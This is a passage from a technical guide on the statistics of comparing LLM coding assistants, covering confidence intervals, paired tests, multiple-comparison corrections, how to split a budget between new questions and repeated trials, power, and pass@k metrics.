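Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller sets. Resampling the questions (the bootstrap) didn't solve the problem. Clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data.

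For a single model's pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose formula is

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N} + \frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{N}}$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. For ten passes out of ten, it gives 72% to 100%. For the team, it gives 52% to 80% for A and 42% to 71% for B. The overlap between these two intervals isn't a test of the difference, because it ignores the pairing.

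The exact version of McNemar's test, used above, treats each disagreement between the models as a coin toss, so it needs no normal approximation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that uses this version when two models disagree on fewer than 25 questions. Marks with partial credit need a different method, such as a permutation test. This test takes the difference between the two models' marks on each question, reverses the signs at random many times, and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With pass-or-fail marks, trying every combination of signs gives the same result as the exact McNemar's test.

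Even exact tests have little power when two models disagree on only a few questions. If they disagree on five and model A wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A result needs at least six disagreements to be significant at the 0.05 level, however large the question set. Exact tests also assume that the questions are independent.

### Sources of error that the marks don't show

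A standard error covers only the kinds of variation present in the data. If the team uses one prompt, one scaffold and one judge, it cannot tell from its 40 marks how the result would change with a different prompt, scaffold or judge.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much this matters by varying such choices systematically. In its tests of safety ratings and political labelling, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for these choices.

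Adding more questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a single judge and prompt. Messing repeatedly sampled from a set of chatbot comparisons in which a model judged which answer was better. With 100 comparisons per sample, intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all his judges and prompts reasonably often. With 2,000, they did so only 78% of the time, because the intervals were narrower but still centered on the result of that one combination.

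Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its published intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also included the choice of tasks and changes in the models' relative performance between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. He recommends treating intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

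The team's claim determines how much of this extra error it should include. Variation between scaffolds matters if the team wants to say that A is the better model in general, but not if its developers will use A or B in the scaffold from the test. In Messing's analysis, the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points per model, or about 5 points for the difference between two models. With the same variation, the team's standard error would rise from 9.3 to about 10.6 points. Messing's main experiments didn't include open-ended reasoning tasks, so his figures may not apply to explanations of code.

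### The top of the SWE-QA ranking

The top three systems on SWE-QA have nearly equal scores. GPT-5.1 with OpenHands scored 70.79, the commercial tool Cursor 70.66, and GLM-4.6 with OpenHands 70.15. Peng and colleagues give no standard errors for these scores, but they report each model's OpenHands score on each of the 15 repositories, which allows a paired comparison.

Treating each repository as one observation also accounts for the clustering. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GLM-4.6 on ten repositories and lower on five, with differences ranging from +3.55 on matplotlib to −1.39 on django. The table shows the average difference and its standard error, along with the same figures for GPT-5.1 versus the larger Qwen3-Coder model. With only 15 observations, the standard error is itself uncertain, so the 95% intervals extend 2.14 standard errors from the average instead of 1.96.

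| Comparison, all with OpenHands | Lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 over GLM-4.6 | 0.64 points | 0.37 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 over Qwen3-Coder-480B | 2.22 points | 0.51 | +1.1 to +3.3 |

The data therefore don't establish that GPT-5.1 is better than GLM-4.6. The same calculation isn't possible for Cursor, which has no published scores by repository. However, a gap of 0.13 points would be significant only if its standard error were below 0.07. There is no good reason to rank the three systems.

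The lead over Qwen3-Coder-480B is more than four standard errors, so a lead of 2.2 points can be convincing on SWE-QA even though a lead of 10 points isn't in the team's test. SWE-QA has 18 times as many questions and gives partial credit, and the differences between these two models were fairly consistent across repositories. Both intervals apply to Python projects similar to these 15 and to this judge. Any bias in the judge towards one model's writing style would change the lead without widening the interval.

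### Comparing 20 models at once on RubberDuckBench

Mohammed and colleagues tested their ranking for significance. Grok 4 came first of 20 models but was significantly better than only the seven lowest, so the paper's main text reports no significant lead over the next 12. The abstract gives this number as nine, but it refers to the three leading models together. The other two leaders are among the 12 models below Grok 4, which explains most of the discrepancy.

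With 15 questions, most comparisons were unsurprisingly inconclusive. The seven significant results also need caution, because Mohammed and colleagues don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. A p-value threshold of 0.05 gives each test a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two models are equally good. Comparing one model with 19 equally good ones would produce about one false alarm on average. Comparing all 20 with each other takes 190 tests and would produce nine or ten.

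The chance of at least one false alarm in *m* independent tests is 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>, which is 26% for six tests and 62% for 19. But comparisons that share a model aren't independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering 400 questions. The six paired tests produced at least one false alarm in 19% of the simulations, which is less than 26% but still almost four times the intended 5%.

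The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, *m*. For 190 tests, a p-value must be below 0.00026. Holm's method also controls the overall false-alarm rate but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all and comparing pairs only if they do.

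He applied these methods to six models of similar size on 1,497 multiple-choice questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either correction. Even a very large question set can fail to distinguish models with close scores. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight differences between models ranked next to each other weren't significant after correction for all 36 pairs. He had only total scores, so he couldn't use a paired test, which might have separated more of the models.

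Correction would make it harder for Grok 4's seven significant results to stay significant, and it wouldn't make any of the other 12 significant. Grok 4's lead may also be partly luck, as is often true of the top model in a long ranking. If 20 equally good models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would score about 9 points above the average by chance. Grok 4 scored 9.1 points above the average of all 20. The real errors may well be smaller than 5 points, but without knowing their size, nobody can tell how much of that lead would remain on new questions.

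A team that compares only models A and B doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons unless it tries A with, say, six different prompts and reports the best result. It then needs the correction even if it never mentions the other five prompts.

### When the difference is not significant

If a careful test finds no significant difference between A and B, that does not show that the two models are equally good or that the team can choose either. The interval of −8 to +28 points includes zero, but it also includes a 20-point lead for A, which would be very noticeable in daily work. A test of almost any two models will find no significant difference if the question set is small enough.

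Showing that two models are about equally good requires a different test. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses such tests to check whether a model's behaviour has changed after further training. When he detects no change, he reports how large a change he could have missed. He also runs an A/A test to confirm that his method finds no difference when there is none.

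To test whether the models are equivalent, the team would decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 5 points either way. It could then call the models equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely between −5 and +5. The test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error. The team's 90% interval runs from about −5 to +25, so the team has shown neither that A is better nor that the models are equivalent. If the models disagreed as often as they did here, the team would need almost 400 questions to show equivalence within 5 points, even if both models scored the same.

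A p-value of 0.42 also doesn't mean that there is a 42% chance that the models are equally good. A Bayesian calculation can estimate the chance that A is better. Suppose that, before the test, the team considers every possible share of wins for A among the disagreements equally likely. After nine wins and five losses, the probability that A would win more than half of such disagreements is about 85%. If the team expects the two models to be closely matched, the probability is lower, because the team considered large leads less likely before the test.

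This is enough evidence for a decision that is easy to reverse. If A and B are equally fast and both fit on the team's machine, it makes sense to install A, since the evidence favours it and a mistake would do little harm. The same evidence isn't enough to justify buying a larger graphics card for A or telling other teams that A understands code better.

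## How many trials to run, and what to report

The team can get stronger evidence about A and B by writing more questions or by repeating the 40 it has. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to write a new question, and on whether the team wants to know about these 40 questions or about similar ones.

### The case for asking each question once

If new questions were free, the team should never repeat one. Suppose it can afford *B* trials of a model, divided into *N* questions with *K* trials each, so that *B* = *NK*. The variance formula from the last section then becomes

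$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{B}$$

The last term is the same however the team divides its trials. The other term shrinks as *N* grows, so the variance is lowest when every trial uses a new question.

Model A's flip rate of 19% implies an average within-question variance of half that, 0.095. The total variance of a single mark is 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219, so the variance between questions is 0.124. With 200 trials, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points for 200 questions asked once, 4.1 for 100 questions asked twice, and 6.0 for 40 questions asked five times.

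This is a much better argument for single trials than low temperature, because it doesn't assume a second trial would give the same result. Messing found the same effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Spending the budget on three trials per question gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on measured variances. But after every question had been asked once, the single-trial plan couldn't reduce the error any further.

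### When questions are expensive

Good questions are rarely free. Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 person-hours on each rubric, whereas another trial on a local machine needs only electricity and time. Let *c<sub>q</sub>* be the cost of preparing a question and *c<sub>t</sub>* the cost of a trial. A budget then buys *N* = budget / (*c<sub>q</sub>* + *Kc<sub>t</sub>*) questions, and the variance is proportional to

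$$\left(\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{K}\right)(c_q + K c_t)$$

Multiplying this out gives one term that grows with *K* and one that shrinks with it. The variance is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_t} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for tests of code generation. The table applies it to model A's variances and shows how much larger the standard error would be with a different number of trials on the same budget.

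| Cost of a question | Best number of trials | One trial | Three trials | Five trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a trial | 1 | best | 19% larger | 40% larger |
| 10 trials | 3 | 9% larger | best | 3% larger |
| 100 trials | 9 | 23% larger | 5% larger | 1% larger |

When questions cost much more than trials, running three trials per question is always close to the best choice, so the team doesn't need an exact estimate of its costs.

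For a comparison of two models, the between-question variance in the rule becomes *ω*², the variance between questions in the true difference between the models. The within-question variance becomes the sum of the two models' variances. A new question serves both models, but an extra trial means running both, so the cost of a trial doubles:

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{2c_t} \cdot \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\omega^2}}$$

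The differences between A's and B's marks had a variance of 0.349. If both models have a within-question variance of 0.095, *ω*² is 0.349 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.159. If adding a question takes the same resources as running 100 trials, the best number of trials per question is then about eight, close to the nine for a single model.

Repetition helps more when the two systems are very similar, because the same questions are hard for both and most of the question noise cancels out. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified and found that the standard error from question noise was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run noise. The rule then gives about four trials even if a question costs no more than a trial. The same may apply to a team comparing two prompts for one model. Repetition helps less at a low temperature, where question noise can be larger than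 run-to-run noise, as in Wang's CRUXEval results.

### What repetition cannot fix

Running more trials of the same 40 questions reduces only part of the uncertainty about how a model would perform on similar questions. The table gives model A's standard error, in percentage points, for claims about these 40 questions and for claims about similar ones.

| Trials per question | Questions like these | These 40 questions |
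|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.6 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues measured this limit by running 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems, with the temperature set to 0.3 where the model allowed it. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14%. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run noise to remove. Repetition would help more on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

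They conclude that the best reason to repeat a run on such a test is to measure the noise. A single run can't show how much of the variance lies within questions, but two or three runs give a rough estimate.

Treating repeated trials as separate questions gives the wrong standard error. Five trials of 40 questions produce 200 marks, and the ordinary formula for 200 independent marks gives a standard error of 3.3 points. The correct figure is 6.0 points if the result is meant to apply to similar questions, and 2.2 if it applies only to these 40. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals pooled in this way were about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

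If the team cares only about the 40 questions, it can concentrate its trials on those whose marks vary. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a share of the trials proportional to the standard deviation of its marks. The team can estimate these standard deviations from a small initial round. Two trials per question would be too few, because a question with a 50% pass rate would get the same mark both times half the time and then receive no further trials. The team also needs to average the marks for each question before averaging across questions, or the unstable questions will count more than the others.

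Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and use disagreements between repeats to set the interval's width. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on the programming test LiveCodeBench, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

### How many runs it takes to detect a difference

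The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each agent needs as

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the score between runs and *Δ* is the true difference. For a significance level of 0.05 and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so *n* is about 15.7 × (*σ*/*Δ*)². With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiments, a 2-point gain requires 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8, or 9 runs. Halving the gain to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36.

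Those figures are for 500 tasks. Run-to-run noise is much larger on 40 questions, so the team needs its own figures. With a within-question variance of 0.095, the standard deviation of a single run's score is √(0.095/40), or 4.87 percentage points.

| True difference | Runs per agent, 500 tasks (*σ* = 1.5) | Runs per model, 40 questions (*σ* = 4.87) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 373 |
| 2 points | 9 | 94 |
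| 5 points | 2 | 15 |
| 10 points | 1 | 4 |
| 20 points | 1 | 1 |

The team therefore needs about four runs of each model to check whether A's 10-point lead on these 40 questions is real. These should all be new, because the original lead prompted the check, and including the runs that produced it would favour A.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that their scores are roughly normally distributed, and that both agents have the same known standard deviation. Bjarnason and colleagues tested for normality, and 11 of their 12 combinations passed, though ten scores per combination are too few for a strict check. The third assumption matters most for the smallest entries in the table, because a single run can be enough only if the team already knows the standard deviation from earlier runs.

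The formula also covers only run-to-run noise, so it applies to claims about the same tasks. For claims about similar questions, Miller gives the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect as

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{N}}$$

In one example with 198 questions, running ten trials per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the team's 40 questions, it is 26 points with one trial, 20 with five and still 18 with unlimited trials. To detect a 10-point difference, the team would need 274 questions asked once or 155 asked five times. The second plan needs 119 fewer questions but about 1,000 more trials across the two models.

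A test with too little power can also mislead when it finds a significant effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such effects tend to be exaggerated. With a standard error of 9.3 points, A's measured lead has to exceed 18 points to be significant for similar questions. If A's true lead were 5 points, any significant result in A's favour would overstate it more than threefold.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

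Repeated trials also show how reliably an assistant answers the same question. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all *k* succeed. If an assistant passes a question in *c* of *m* trials, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the last two for that question as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

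They then average each measure over all the questions. The expression $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *m* trials. Suppose an assistant passes a question in three of five trials, and *k* is 2. Of the ten possible pairs of trials, only one contains both failures, so pass@2 is 0.9. Three pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 0.3. Pass@1 is 0.6.

Two assistants with the same pass@1 can be very different to work with:

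| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes half the questions and always fails the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a 50% chance on every question | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

pass@1 is the relevant measure for a developer who asks a question once and reads the answer. pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a set of unit tests that the code must pass. It is a poor guide for explanations, because a developer who gets three conflicting accounts of a function may not know which is right. pass@k also rises with *k* even for a weak assistant. If an assistant has a 10% chance of success on each attempt at every question, its pass@10 is 65%. Brooker (2026) is dismissive of the measure in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*.

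pass^k matters when an assistant works unattended and every failure is costly. It is sensitive to mistakes in scoring, however. If the judge wrongly fails 2% of correct answers at random, even a perfect assistant has a pass^5 of only 90%.

If the marks are perfectly repeatable, all three measures are equal. The assistant may still be unreliable in daily use, where developers will word the same question differently.

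### Choosing the best answer and ranking the models

A few runs may be enough to get a good result but too few to show which agent is better. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three rule-abiding runs raised the median score by 0.0081 over a single run. They estimate that distinguishing two agents on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

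Choosing the best attempt worked because the agents' programs could be scored on a separate set of flights, and those scores ranked the programs almost exactly as the hidden test did. Developers usually have no such score for an explanation of their code.

The best run is also a bad basis for comparing models. With a standard deviation of 4.87 points, the best of five identical runs is on average 5.7 points above the model's true score. This gap is larger for a model whose results vary more or that the team ran more often.

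### A procedure for the test

Before running any trials, the team should fix every setting and write down the smallest difference that would change its decision, the number of trials, the pass rule, and how it will handle timeouts and analyze the results. If 40 questions are too few to detect that difference, the team should add more or make a narrower claim.

Next, the team runs an A/A test, in which each model answers the questions twice. The team restarts the server between runs and, if the temperature is above 0, uses a different seed each time. It then counts the marks that changed. If 7 of A's marks and 9 of B's change, the flip rate is 16/80, or 20%, and the average within-question variance is 0.10. The team can put this variance into the formulas above.

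An A/A test can also reveal mistakes in the setup. If every answer is identical at a temperature of 0.1, the server is probably reusing a seed. If marks change at temperature 0 when requests are sent one at a time, the cause may be a timeout, changing tool output or a leftover prompt cache. Passos ran a few trial tasks before his main experiment and found three faults that would have given plausible but wrong results. One made the agent's memory unavailable, so the experiment would have tested a feature that wasn't working.

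In the main test, the team should interleave the runs rather than finish all of A's before starting B's. Otherwise, a change in the machine's temperature, free memory or software could look like a difference between the models. The order A, B, B, A cancels out a steady drift and requires few model changes. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every pairing in their main experiment, so a slow machine couldn't disadvantage just one pairing. But they ran their larger model a day after the smaller one and acknowledge that they can't rule out a change in the hosted service in between.

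The team should save a record of every trial, with the question, model, run number, seed, full answer, mark, duration and reason for stopping, because total scores aren't enough to calculate a paired standard error or a flip rate. Individual records also show whether a lead depends on one odd result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test of five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the advantage on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035. The book recommends three repeats as a workable minimum, though three runs still give an unstable estimate of the noise.

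The team should stop at the planned number of runs, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant raises the chance of a false alarm. If the team later extends the test, it should report the original result alongside the new one, as Passos did when 50 more tasks reversed his first result.

### What to report

Readers should be able to repeat the test and judge how far to trust the difference. The table lists the details to include.

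| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | Repository commit, version of the question set and installed packages |
| Model file | Exact name, quantisation and checksum |
| Software | Build of the inference program, GPU driver, and version of the scaffold and its prompts |
| Hardware | GPU and CPU, memory, and any split of the model between them |
| Decoding | Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed for each run |
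| Server load | Number of parallel requests, prompt-cache setting and any deterministic mode |
| Limits | Maximum steps, time and output length, and the number of trials that reached them |
| Scoring | Rubric, pass rule, and the judge with its prompt |
| Trials | Number of questions, trials per question, flip rate and exclusions |
| Result | Both scores, the paired difference and its interval, and the claim the interval supports |
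| Selection | Every model, prompt and setting that the team tried |

Hardware and limits belong in the list because they can change scores by more than the gap between competing models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

The interval should be labelled with the claim it supports, because the same data give different intervals for different claims. Suppose that, after five trials per question, A passes 66% and B 59.5%. With the variances used above, the 95% interval for A's 6.5-point lead on these 40 questions runs from about 0.5 to 12.5 points. The interval for its lead on similar questions in general runs from about −7 to +20 points. The team could report that A did better on these 40 questions, but not that A is better at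 answering questions about the repository.

### When one trial is enough

One trial per question is enough to support a claim about similar questions if the team has many independent questions and reports a paired interval. That interval already includes the run-to-run noise, so the team doesn't have to show that repeated runs give the same answers. Running each question once is often the best use of the budget when new questions are easy to produce.

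One trial is enough to support a claim about a fixed list of questions if an A/A test finds no changed marks and developers will use the assistant under the same conditions. With 40 questions, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 7% even if the test finds no changes, so a lead of one or two questions would remain doubtful.

A single trial can also settle a comparison when the lead is far larger than A's four questions.
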